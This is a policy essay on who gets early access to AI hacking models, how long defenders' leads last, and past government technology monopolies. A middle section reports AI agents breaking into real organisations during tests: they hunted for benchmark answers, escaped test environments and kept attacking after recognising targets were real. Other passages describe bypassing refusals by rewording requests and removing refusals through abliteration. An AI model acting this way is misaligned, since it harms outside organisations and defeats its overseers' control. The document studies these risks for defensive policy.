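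That is a drawback of verified access, but the developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, and the other 4,999 users can keep fixing things. Giving 200 organisations a longer lead is better only if they can protect most of what matters, and the Hugging Face case suggests that they can't protect some of it.

The objection is much harder to answer when a developer proposes to publish the weights of its most capable model, because everyone's lead ends that day. But people can want good open models without wanting the most capable ones published. Open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones in July, yet Hugging Face still found one good enough to investigate a sophisticated attack. A developer could keep its newest model closed for some months while defenders use older open models as a fallback. This compromise abandons the goal of giving every defender the best tool,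 and it works only while someone keeps publishing capable open models.

Wide access also helps small defenders less than its supporters sometimes imply, because they lack money as well as permission. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, puts the cost of OpenAI's Linux work at $1.2 million. That is around $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws, which is cheap for professional security research, but the total is far more than most volunteer projects could pay. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. For a small water company, that subsidy may matter more than how strict the vetting is.

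### How far the two camps had converged by late 2026

By December the two companies' programmes looked similar. Each sold the public a model with strict safeguards, offered models with looser safeguards to people doing defensive work, and reserved the most permissive versions for organisations with a reason to attack systems. Both had also started reaching smaller organisations through security companies. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that these firms use the models on their customers' behalf without giving them access.

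Anthropic moved towards wide access by opening its programme to individuals, while OpenAI moved the other way. An independent researcher with Daybreak Blue faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as the public and cannot apply for Red. That researcher can apply to Anthropic's lowest tier to use a Mythos model, so Anthropic's programme is now formally more open to individuals. The difference may be small in practice, because that tier's safeguards stopped nearly all the simulated operations in Anthropic's test.

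OpenAI also makes more of the decisions it had hoped to avoid. For example, it now considers how much an applicant could strengthen others' security, which is close to the IAPS idea of ranking defenders by how much of society depends on them. This is not quite a reversal, because OpenAI had said in April that more permissive models would need tighter limits, and it considers the models it restricts most far more dangerous than anything it was offering then. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of customers because the model could greatly increase cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Anthropic had given much the same reason for Glasswing seven months earlier.

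Some security researchers outside the top tiers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch. OpenAI could address that complaint by loosening the limits. It can offer less to defenders who want a model that nobody can switch off, because both companies keep the weights of their cyber models private.

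## The case that order of access is not what matters most

Anthropic and OpenAI both think the order of access greatly affects how much harm follows. Other researchers think the technology itself matters more, because some attacks are hard to stop however early defenders start. Others think it matters more how well everyone prepares, including the many organisations that will never get early access. A further objection is that the first holders of a capability can cause the harm themselves, as happened in 2026 when AI agents that the two companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

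These are objections to the claim that order of access matters most, not to the weaker claim that giving defenders access first helps.

### When better tools on both sides help the attacker

The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, at a given level of technology. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how that balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their analysis, a better tool counts as more investment, because a tool that finds flaws twice as fast has much the same effect as doubling the number of people looking.

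They use a simple model of zero-days. A program contains N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. Each side finds its flaws at random, independently of the other, and programmers add no new ones in the meantime. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have not found it too. On average, the attackers are left with

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, as long as neither side has run out of flaws to find.

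Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If attackers and defenders each find 10, their lists will overlap by about one flaw, which leaves the attackers with nine. If each side finds 50, the attackers have 25. If each side finds 90, the attackers have nine again, and if both sides find everything, they have none. Equal improvements therefore help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

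They find the same pattern in ground invasions. An invader can concentrate its forces on a gap in a small army's line, but a large enough army can hold the whole border. They think missile attacks on a ship are different and probably favour the attacker at every level of spending, because the ship's own missiles would get in each other's way before they could block every path to it. The long-run outcome depends on whether defenders can cover every point that an attacker might choose.

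If this is right, the power of a new tool can matter more than who gets it first. If an AI raises the number of flaws each side finds from 10 to 50, the formula gives attackers 25 usable flaws once both sides have the AI, up from nine, even if defenders had it first. If the AI instead raises the number to 95, attackers are left with about five, even if everyone gets it on the same day.

However, the model cannot show that order is unimportant, because it leaves out time. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that it treats a conflict as a single round, in which both sides make all their investments at once. They expect that more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they did not explore this in depth. They also deliberately set aside the advantage of moving first, which earlier scholars had treated as a separate subject.

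A head start changes the result in the same example. Suppose defenders have the AI to themselves long enough to find 90 of the 100 flaws. If attackers then get access and find 50, only about five of those are still usable, compared with 25 if both sides had stopped at 50. A long enough lead can get defenders past the stage where better tools favour attackers, provided the fixes reach users.

Another assumption in the model is that attackers and defenders find different flaws by chance. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. If both sides found the same 50, attackers would have none left to exploit. Project Zero and Anthropic both said in November 2026 that rediscovery was becoming more common, which fits that prediction. But the overlap protects people only if defenders patch a flaw before attackers exploit it, so the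 benefit again depends on who finds the flaw first.

Defenders may also not make the investments that the model assumes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to adopt new security tools, observes that attackers gain from any investment that defenders fail to match. A hospital with no money for security doesn't reach the favourable part of the curve, even if good tools exist.

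*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours. It argues that, whatever the answer, people should use technology and policy to push the balance further towards defence. Giving defenders a tool first is one way to do this.

### When there is little for defenders to do with a lead

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research that people could misuse helps defenders more than attackers.

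How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to have thought of it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to spread once found.

Software flaws are much easier for defenders to fix than flaws in locks. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it can reach most users over the internet. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key for a whole building from one ordinary key. He saw no simple and fully effective remedy except to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

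Some weaknesses are part of ordinary life and can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. Their most extreme example is uranium enrichment. If scientists had published the details in the 1960s, countries such as India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but no better at protecting their own, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a stronger bunker.

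A head start helps defenders little when there is almost no defence they could build with it. Even permanently better tools may not be enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts how proteins behave. A very capable one may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one. If no defence exists, whether attackers get the capability at all matters much more than whether defenders get it a few months earlier. Giving some users early access could even do harm, because any of them could leak the capability.

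Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers were borrowing habits of openness from computer security without checking that the same conditions held. They tentatively concluded that publication would favour defenders less often in AI than in computer security. But they wrote in 2020, largely about fake text and imitated voices. Their doubts apply more to an AI that deceives people than to one that finds mistakes in code, because they thought defence was easiest when the weakness was in software.

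Their framework also leaves plenty of room for the order of access to matter. They write that the effect of disclosure depends on what knowledge is shared, "to whom, and when", and suggest that researchers could prepare defensive tools and publish those first. So the nature of the technology limits how much defenders could gain from a lead, and the order of access partly determines how much of that gain they get. The possible gain is large for flaw-finding AI and close to nothing for uranium enrichment.

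Developers often have to decide who gets access first before they know whether a new model will favour attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on AI defences may also speed up attacks, and that the balance between the two can shift unpredictably. This uncertainty is some reason to give defenders early access as a precaution, provided that they can keep the model secure.

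### Time to prepare and privileged access

People who stress preparation often agree with advocates of early access that dangerous capabilities will spread, but they draw a different conclusion. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made this argument in 2025, in reply to proposals to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes the most capable models at any moment from models that reach a fixed level of ability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any given level falls quickly. Toner says a task that once needed a world-class computing centre can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. She asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Because soil contains tiny amounts of uranium,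 inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough land.

Toner therefore wants society to concentrate on using the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability becomes widely available. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences, encouraging companies to build defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover from major attacks. For biology, she suggests measures such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease more closely. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch. Many of these measures don't require access to the new model, and some don't require AI at all.

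Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) already made a more general version of this argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. Measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. A hospital, for example, could avoid some attacks by keeping its scanners off the internet, defend against others by installing patches, and remedy the rest by practising how to restore patient records from a backup. They argue that controlling who has AI becomes less practical as more companies build it, and that such control also blocks useful work.

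The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view, though they are less alarmed about AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and predicts that drastic measures to control AI would make matters worse. In another essay for the Institute, on whether AI justifies extraordinary government action, they note that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. They prefer defences spread across society to reliance on a single chokepoint.

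On this view, time to prepare matters more than the order of access. A water company outside every access programme has no head start, but it has the same adaptation buffer as Microsoft, as long as someone tells it what is coming. It can use those months to replace old machines, install overdue updates, and rehearse running the pumps by hand.

A developer could give people time to prepare without giving anyone privileged access, by announcing what its model can do, describing the attacks to expect, and letting no outsider use the model for six months. It could also quietly share the model with 50 companies, which would give them a head start and leave everyone else without warning. Project Glasswing combined a public warning with restricted access. The number of flaws that partners found is evidence about the effect of restricted access, but it doesn't measure how many other organisations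 heard the warning and improved their security, so it can't settle which of the two did more good.

Defenders of early access can reply that much useful preparation depends on somebody having the model. Even a careful company could not have installed a patch for the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw before anyone had found it. A few organisations with access can find such flaws and write the patches, and everyone else can then install them during the buffer. Toner's own list includes building defensive tools with the best models. She also approves of delaying open releases, because the delay helps create the buffer.

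That reply works better for widely used software than for systems that only one organisation runs. General preparation still helps if thieves steal the model and the early users lose their lead, because backups work even against an intruder who used a flaw nobody predicted.

People may not use the time to prepare. Most organisations had good reasons to install updates and keep backups even before AI could find flaws, but many did not do so. A six-month warning may not change that without money or legal pressure. Toner also accepts that the buffer could be too short, and says she doesn't like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Her argument then has the same problem as the case for early access, because both depend on people finishing a lot of work before attackers catch up.

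### When the first holder causes the harm

In 2026, some of the most carefully restricted models harmed outsiders while their own developers were using them. The first-access test doesn't account for this kind of harm, because it assumes that a capability is safe with defenders and dangerous with attackers.

The Hugging Face break-in in July is the best known case. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model it never planned to release drove most of the activity. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent.

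The attack was much larger than it first seemed. The research institute METR counted roughly 700 agents that directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI said that customer data was unaffected. Its own technical report showed that it had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

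Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

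In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, taking passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it continued the attack.

In another case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used login details it collected there to get further into the company's network. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

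In the last test, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic sees some sign of progress in the newest model's behaviour, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from both companies also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though a count that large probably includes many minor ones. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that California's attorney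 general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 incidents and inadequate isolation of its experimental models. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says every large developer faces the same risks.

By the usual first-access test, nothing had gone wrong in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, because no criminal had obtained the models and the people running them were trying to measure a danger before release. The test covers misuse by people, so it misses harm that an AI agent causes while its legitimate holder is using it for a legitimate purpose. A developer could therefore give defenders a long head start and still cause damage during that time. This omission could matter much more as models improve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet,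 at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is one person's forecast, and the harm reported so far is far smaller.

The incidents do not show that wider access would have been safer. Each additional organisation running powerful agents with few safeguards could make the same kind of mistake with its own test network, so the risk of accidents is, if anything, a reason to keep the first group small. The incidents also do not show that Glasswing partners or Daybreak customers are likely to cause similar harm, because the models in these tests ran without the safeguards that developers put on their products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

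A supporter of the first-access test can also point out that a developer always has its own model before anyone else, so changing the order of access could not have prevented these break-ins. Better containment might have prevented them. Anthropic's list of measures that could have helped includes checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs during it, and telling the model which systems were off limits. Ordinary preparation by the three organisations might also have kept the models out, since they got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

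Anyone using the test still has to deal with these accidents, because the test depends on the kind of work that caused them. A developer has to measure how well a model can hack before deciding who should have it. In a short appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the main remedy for unintended harm may be to fix the technology itself, possibly before release. A delay would then give the developer time to correct the model and defenders time to repair their software.

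It would also give outsiders time to check the developer. OpenAI has announced a pilot programme that lets four independent research groups study its internal systems, including experimental models. One group, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models are hiding unwanted behaviour, but only in models and training periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on beforehand.

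## How long a lead lasts before attackers catch up

The head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders may have ended at the end of August 2026 or may last until the middle of 2027, depending on which test one trusts and how far ahead the model was in April.

### Ways for attackers to get an equivalent

A rival company can train a comparable model, and OpenAI nearly did so within weeks of the Mythos announcement. A rival's closed model helps attackers only if they can get past its safeguards, but some do so easily. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was doing authorised testing. They flagged a total of ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and continued.

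Once a model's weights are public, attackers don't need anyone's permission to use it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. Anthropic's researchers then used a technique called abliteration to remove the model's refusals. Kumari reports that the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of the three sets of harmful requests the researchers tried, while the model kept most of its general scientific ability. Other developers published modified versions within days of the launch.

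A developer can also copy some of a model's skill by training on its answers (distillation). The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its own model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may transfer hacking skill less well than other skills, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced offensive requests and leave few such answers to copy. This is a guess, but it fits K3's strong results on general benchmarks and weak results on writing exploits.

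Zhipu improved its model's hacking through further training. According to KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which uses the same base model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. Only two months separated the models, so a company that is behind on hacking can catch up considerably without training a new model from scratch.

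An attacker who steals a model's weights gets the original model with no lag. Comparisons of release dates miss such thefts, because a thief has no reason to announce them. These comparisons also miss people who use a restricted model without permission.

Attackers can also get more out of a weaker model by building better tools around it. In November the Israeli company A Security tested seven models inside its own attack system, in which four AI agents work together to break into websites with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, while the best closed model averaged 86%. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85. The system gave every model the same 100 leads, and A Security did not test Mythos or any other Anthropic model.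 The results suggest that the gap between models can disappear when they all run inside a good enough system, though they don't show that open models are better at hacking in general.

Uren thinks the hacker in Addis Ababa could have automated his work just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could have run on his own machine. Defenders with restricted models have little lead left in everyday hacking of this kind, but they may still have one in harder work, such as writing a new exploit for an up-to-date browser.

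### Followers get there more cheaply while leaders move on

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect, which Toner's argument relies on, is that more companies can reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that the richest developers can train better models with the money they already spend. The best capability available in April can therefore spread widely while the leading developers move further ahead.

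In 2026, while Zhipu was closing in on Mythos Preview, OpenAI's newer models were doing things that nobody had seen an AI do by April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs as $168.

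Those models ran without safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a vetted security team that can use such a model probably has a lead over attackers in breaking into well-protected networks, even if it has lost its lead in the things Mythos Preview could do. A claim that defenders are six months ahead therefore means little unless it specifies the capability.

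### How testers measure the lag

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in models anyone can download. Testers usually measure it by taking an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that scored about as well, and counting the months between their releases.

In July, AISI compared models on 70 tasks that each test a single skill, such as breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. It gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts that lag at 4.3 months (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the 70 tasks normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience, so the result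 is better evidence about ordinary skill than about the most dangerous work.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack. Taking over its simulated network "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines, requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

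These results gave AISI its range of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But the gap in ability may not have shrunk, because the leading models are now improving faster. AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that the best models can complete reliably. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and revised that to 4.7 months in February. A lag of 6 to 10 months at the slower pace is about 0.8 to 1.3 doublings, and a lag of 4 to 7 months at the faster pace is about 0.9 to 1.5. Defenders with a fixed amount of repair work still have fewer months to finish it.

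Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Most of them test how well a model can write exploits. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The benchmark uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. The leading American models reached the last stage, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 reached it for none. On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps and the American models 28.5. The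 two institutes call these results preliminary, partly because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

### Why the figures disagree

The choice of test can change the measured lag by a few months, even for the same model. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models in September, according to Kumari, while Epoch's estimate a month later was six to seven months. Each group combined several benchmarks into one score, but they didn't use the same ones.

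Easy tests make models look more alike than they are. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws. But in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI had already judged in June that the leading models scored so close to the maximum that the benchmark could barely separate them.

The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. K3's average of 17 steps on The Last Ones is close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 managed, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and Opus 4.6 was about five months older. But K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. By that measure, it was little more than three months behind Mythos Preview. The average should matter more to a defender worried about a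 typical attack, and the first success to one worried about a criminal who has time to keep trying.

None of these figures for hacking gives a basis for estimating the lag in another field, such as biology, because the lag varies widely even between skills that people can test on a computer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February in cybersecurity but only one from December in overall ability, so its lag was shorter in cybersecurity. Epoch found the reverse. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured an average lag of four months in general ability since January, shorter than Epoch's figure for cybersecurity. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind. AISI also warns against using its results to estimate the lag in other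 fields.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

A typical lag predicts when attackers will match Mythos Preview only if Mythos Preview was a typical leading model. AISI cautioned in July that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Anthropic's lead over its main rival seemed to last only weeks, judging by test results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the next best model. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview.

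But AISI had been testing an early version of Mythos Preview. When it tested the version that Glasswing partners were using, the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. So the partners had a better model than the first comparisons suggested, and GPT-5.5 had not fully caught up with it.

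Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding flaws from writing exploits for them. For writing exploits, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The model could have been much better, or companies could have spent far more on looking because Anthropic was subsidising the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no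 evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He wrote that the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true", and complained that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures. The complaint is fair, but it weakens his claim because, as one of his readers pointed out, outsiders cannot rule out an advantage using data they have not seen.

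Some outside evidence suggests that Mythos Preview has an advantage. The security company XBOW, which had early access, found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money. Schneier is probably right that other models can find many of the same flaws, though wrong to imply they are equally good at it. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits, which is much stronger evidence of an advantage.

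Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers must also write exploits. If Mythos Preview was far ahead only at writing exploits, keeping it from attackers denied them something valuable, but the partners could have done much of their searching with models already on sale. Their main advantage would have been fewer false alarms, because a model that can write a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real.

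Epoch's two estimates together imply a longer lead than either would alone. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, closed models advancing at the usual rate would reach its level in November. If open models are another six to seven months behind, they would reach it in May or June 2027. This date is rough because it assumes that open models advance at a steady pace, a pattern GLM-5.3 did not fit, and the wide confidence interval alone could move it by half a year.

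### Anthropic's forecast against what arrived

Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview 6 to 12 months after 2 June 2026. That period began on 2 December and runs until June 2027, so it is too early to say for certain whether the forecast was right.

The first dangerous release may already have come sooner than Anthropic expected. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, less than three months after the forecast. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, reported by Kumari, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic wants governments to test such models, so it has a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is. But CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag supports Anthropic's result, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3's August launch. Epoch's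 index suggests a longer lag, placing GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of about February.

Anthropic's forecast that *many* companies would match Mythos Preview looks less secure. OpenAI has almost certainly passed it, since its Astra models solved a much harder network than The Last Ones, but OpenAI restricts its strongest cyber models. Zhipu is close to Mythos Preview on at least one demanding test, while Moonshot was well behind in July. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of how its models could cause harm, predicted that within a year Mythos would look "quite dumb" beside newer models. It may already look that way beside OpenAI's best models.

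### Each defender's own lead

Each Glasswing member's head start depends on when the member joined and when attackers catch up. If attackers get an equivalent seven months after 7 April, the upper end of both AISI's range and Epoch's, the head start is seven months for the first partners, five for the organisations Anthropic added on 2 June, and one for those it admitted on 6 October. The table compares this date with the earlier and later dates that the evidence could support.

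| When the defender got access | Attackers catch up at the end of August 2026 | On 7 November 2026 | In early June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Almost 5 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2 June | Almost 3 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 6 October | None | 1 month | 8 months |

A defender who joined in June instead of April lost about two months of the possible lead. That is 40% of it if attackers caught up in August, but closer to 14% if they catch up in June 2027. A developer's delay in admitting defenders therefore matters more if the lag is short.

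The table also overstates the defenders' lead. The organisations Anthropic added in June had to meet its security requirements before getting access, so some must have started after the announcement. Attackers lost little time by comparison, because versions of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals were online within days.

### A test that could settle the dispute

It is still unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws, or when a freely downloadable model first matched it. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

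Testers could use Glasswing's own results to compare Mythos Preview with older models. They could take programs in which partners found flaws that software makers have since fixed, and run several models on the unfixed versions with the same budget and tools. They would have to include models such as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released before the partners started looking, so it could not have learned the answers in training. If Opus 4.6 found most of the same flaws, the surge in April and May came mainly from spending. If it found few of them, Mythos Preview was better. Anthropic and its partners would have to let outsiders see which flaws they found, as Schneier wanted.

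To find out when the lead ends, testers could compare every new open-weight model with the April version of Mythos Preview on fresh software. They should also let skilled people build the best tools they can around each model, because attackers will. Some of this work has begun. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. A similar trial with Mythos Preview would show whether it could have done more for the same money.

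The results could point to a shorter lead as well as a longer one. GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on AISI's tasks, and anyone could download it from 13 June. If Opus 4.6 can find most of what the partners found, attackers could have been using GLM-5.2 to find the same flaws since mid-June, and the first partners' head start in finding them would have been about two months at most.

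## How long governments kept past strategic technologies to themselves

Estimates of AI leads cover only a few years and mostly concern companies that sell or publish what they build. Governments were trying to keep strategic technologies to themselves long before then. In the cases below, exclusive use lasted from nine months to about 30 years, and one government wrongly believed it had a lead.

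Most of these governments wanted an advantage in war or spying, and few used the time to repair anything, so these cases are better evidence of how long exclusive access lasts than of whether it protects people.

| Technology and first holder | Exclusive use began | Exclusive use ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (United States) | 1945 | 1949 | The Soviet Union built one, helped by spies and published information |
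| Hydrogen bomb (United States) | November 1952 | August 1953, or November 1955 for a similar design | The Soviet Union built one |
| Radar-jamming foil (Britain) | Never | Never | Germany had invented it independently |
| Public-key cryptography (Britain) | 1970 for the idea, 1973 for a method | 1976 for the idea, 1977 for a method | Academics reinvented it |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and the US National Security Agency) | By 1974 | About 1990 | Academics reinvented it |
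| Full-accuracy GPS (United States) | 1990 | 2000 | The government stopped degrading the civilian signal |
| Stealth aircraft (United States) | 1980s | 2010s, for a less capable Chinese fighter | China developed its own |
| Armed drones (United States) | 2001 | By the mid-2010s | Other countries bought them or built their own |
| EternalBlue, a hacking tool (United States) | By early 2012 | April 2017 | Someone stole it and published it |

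The end date of a government's monopoly often depends on what counts as an equivalent technology. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb only nine months after the first American test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But that bomb had a different and less powerful design, and the Soviet Union didn't test one of the American kind until more than two years later.

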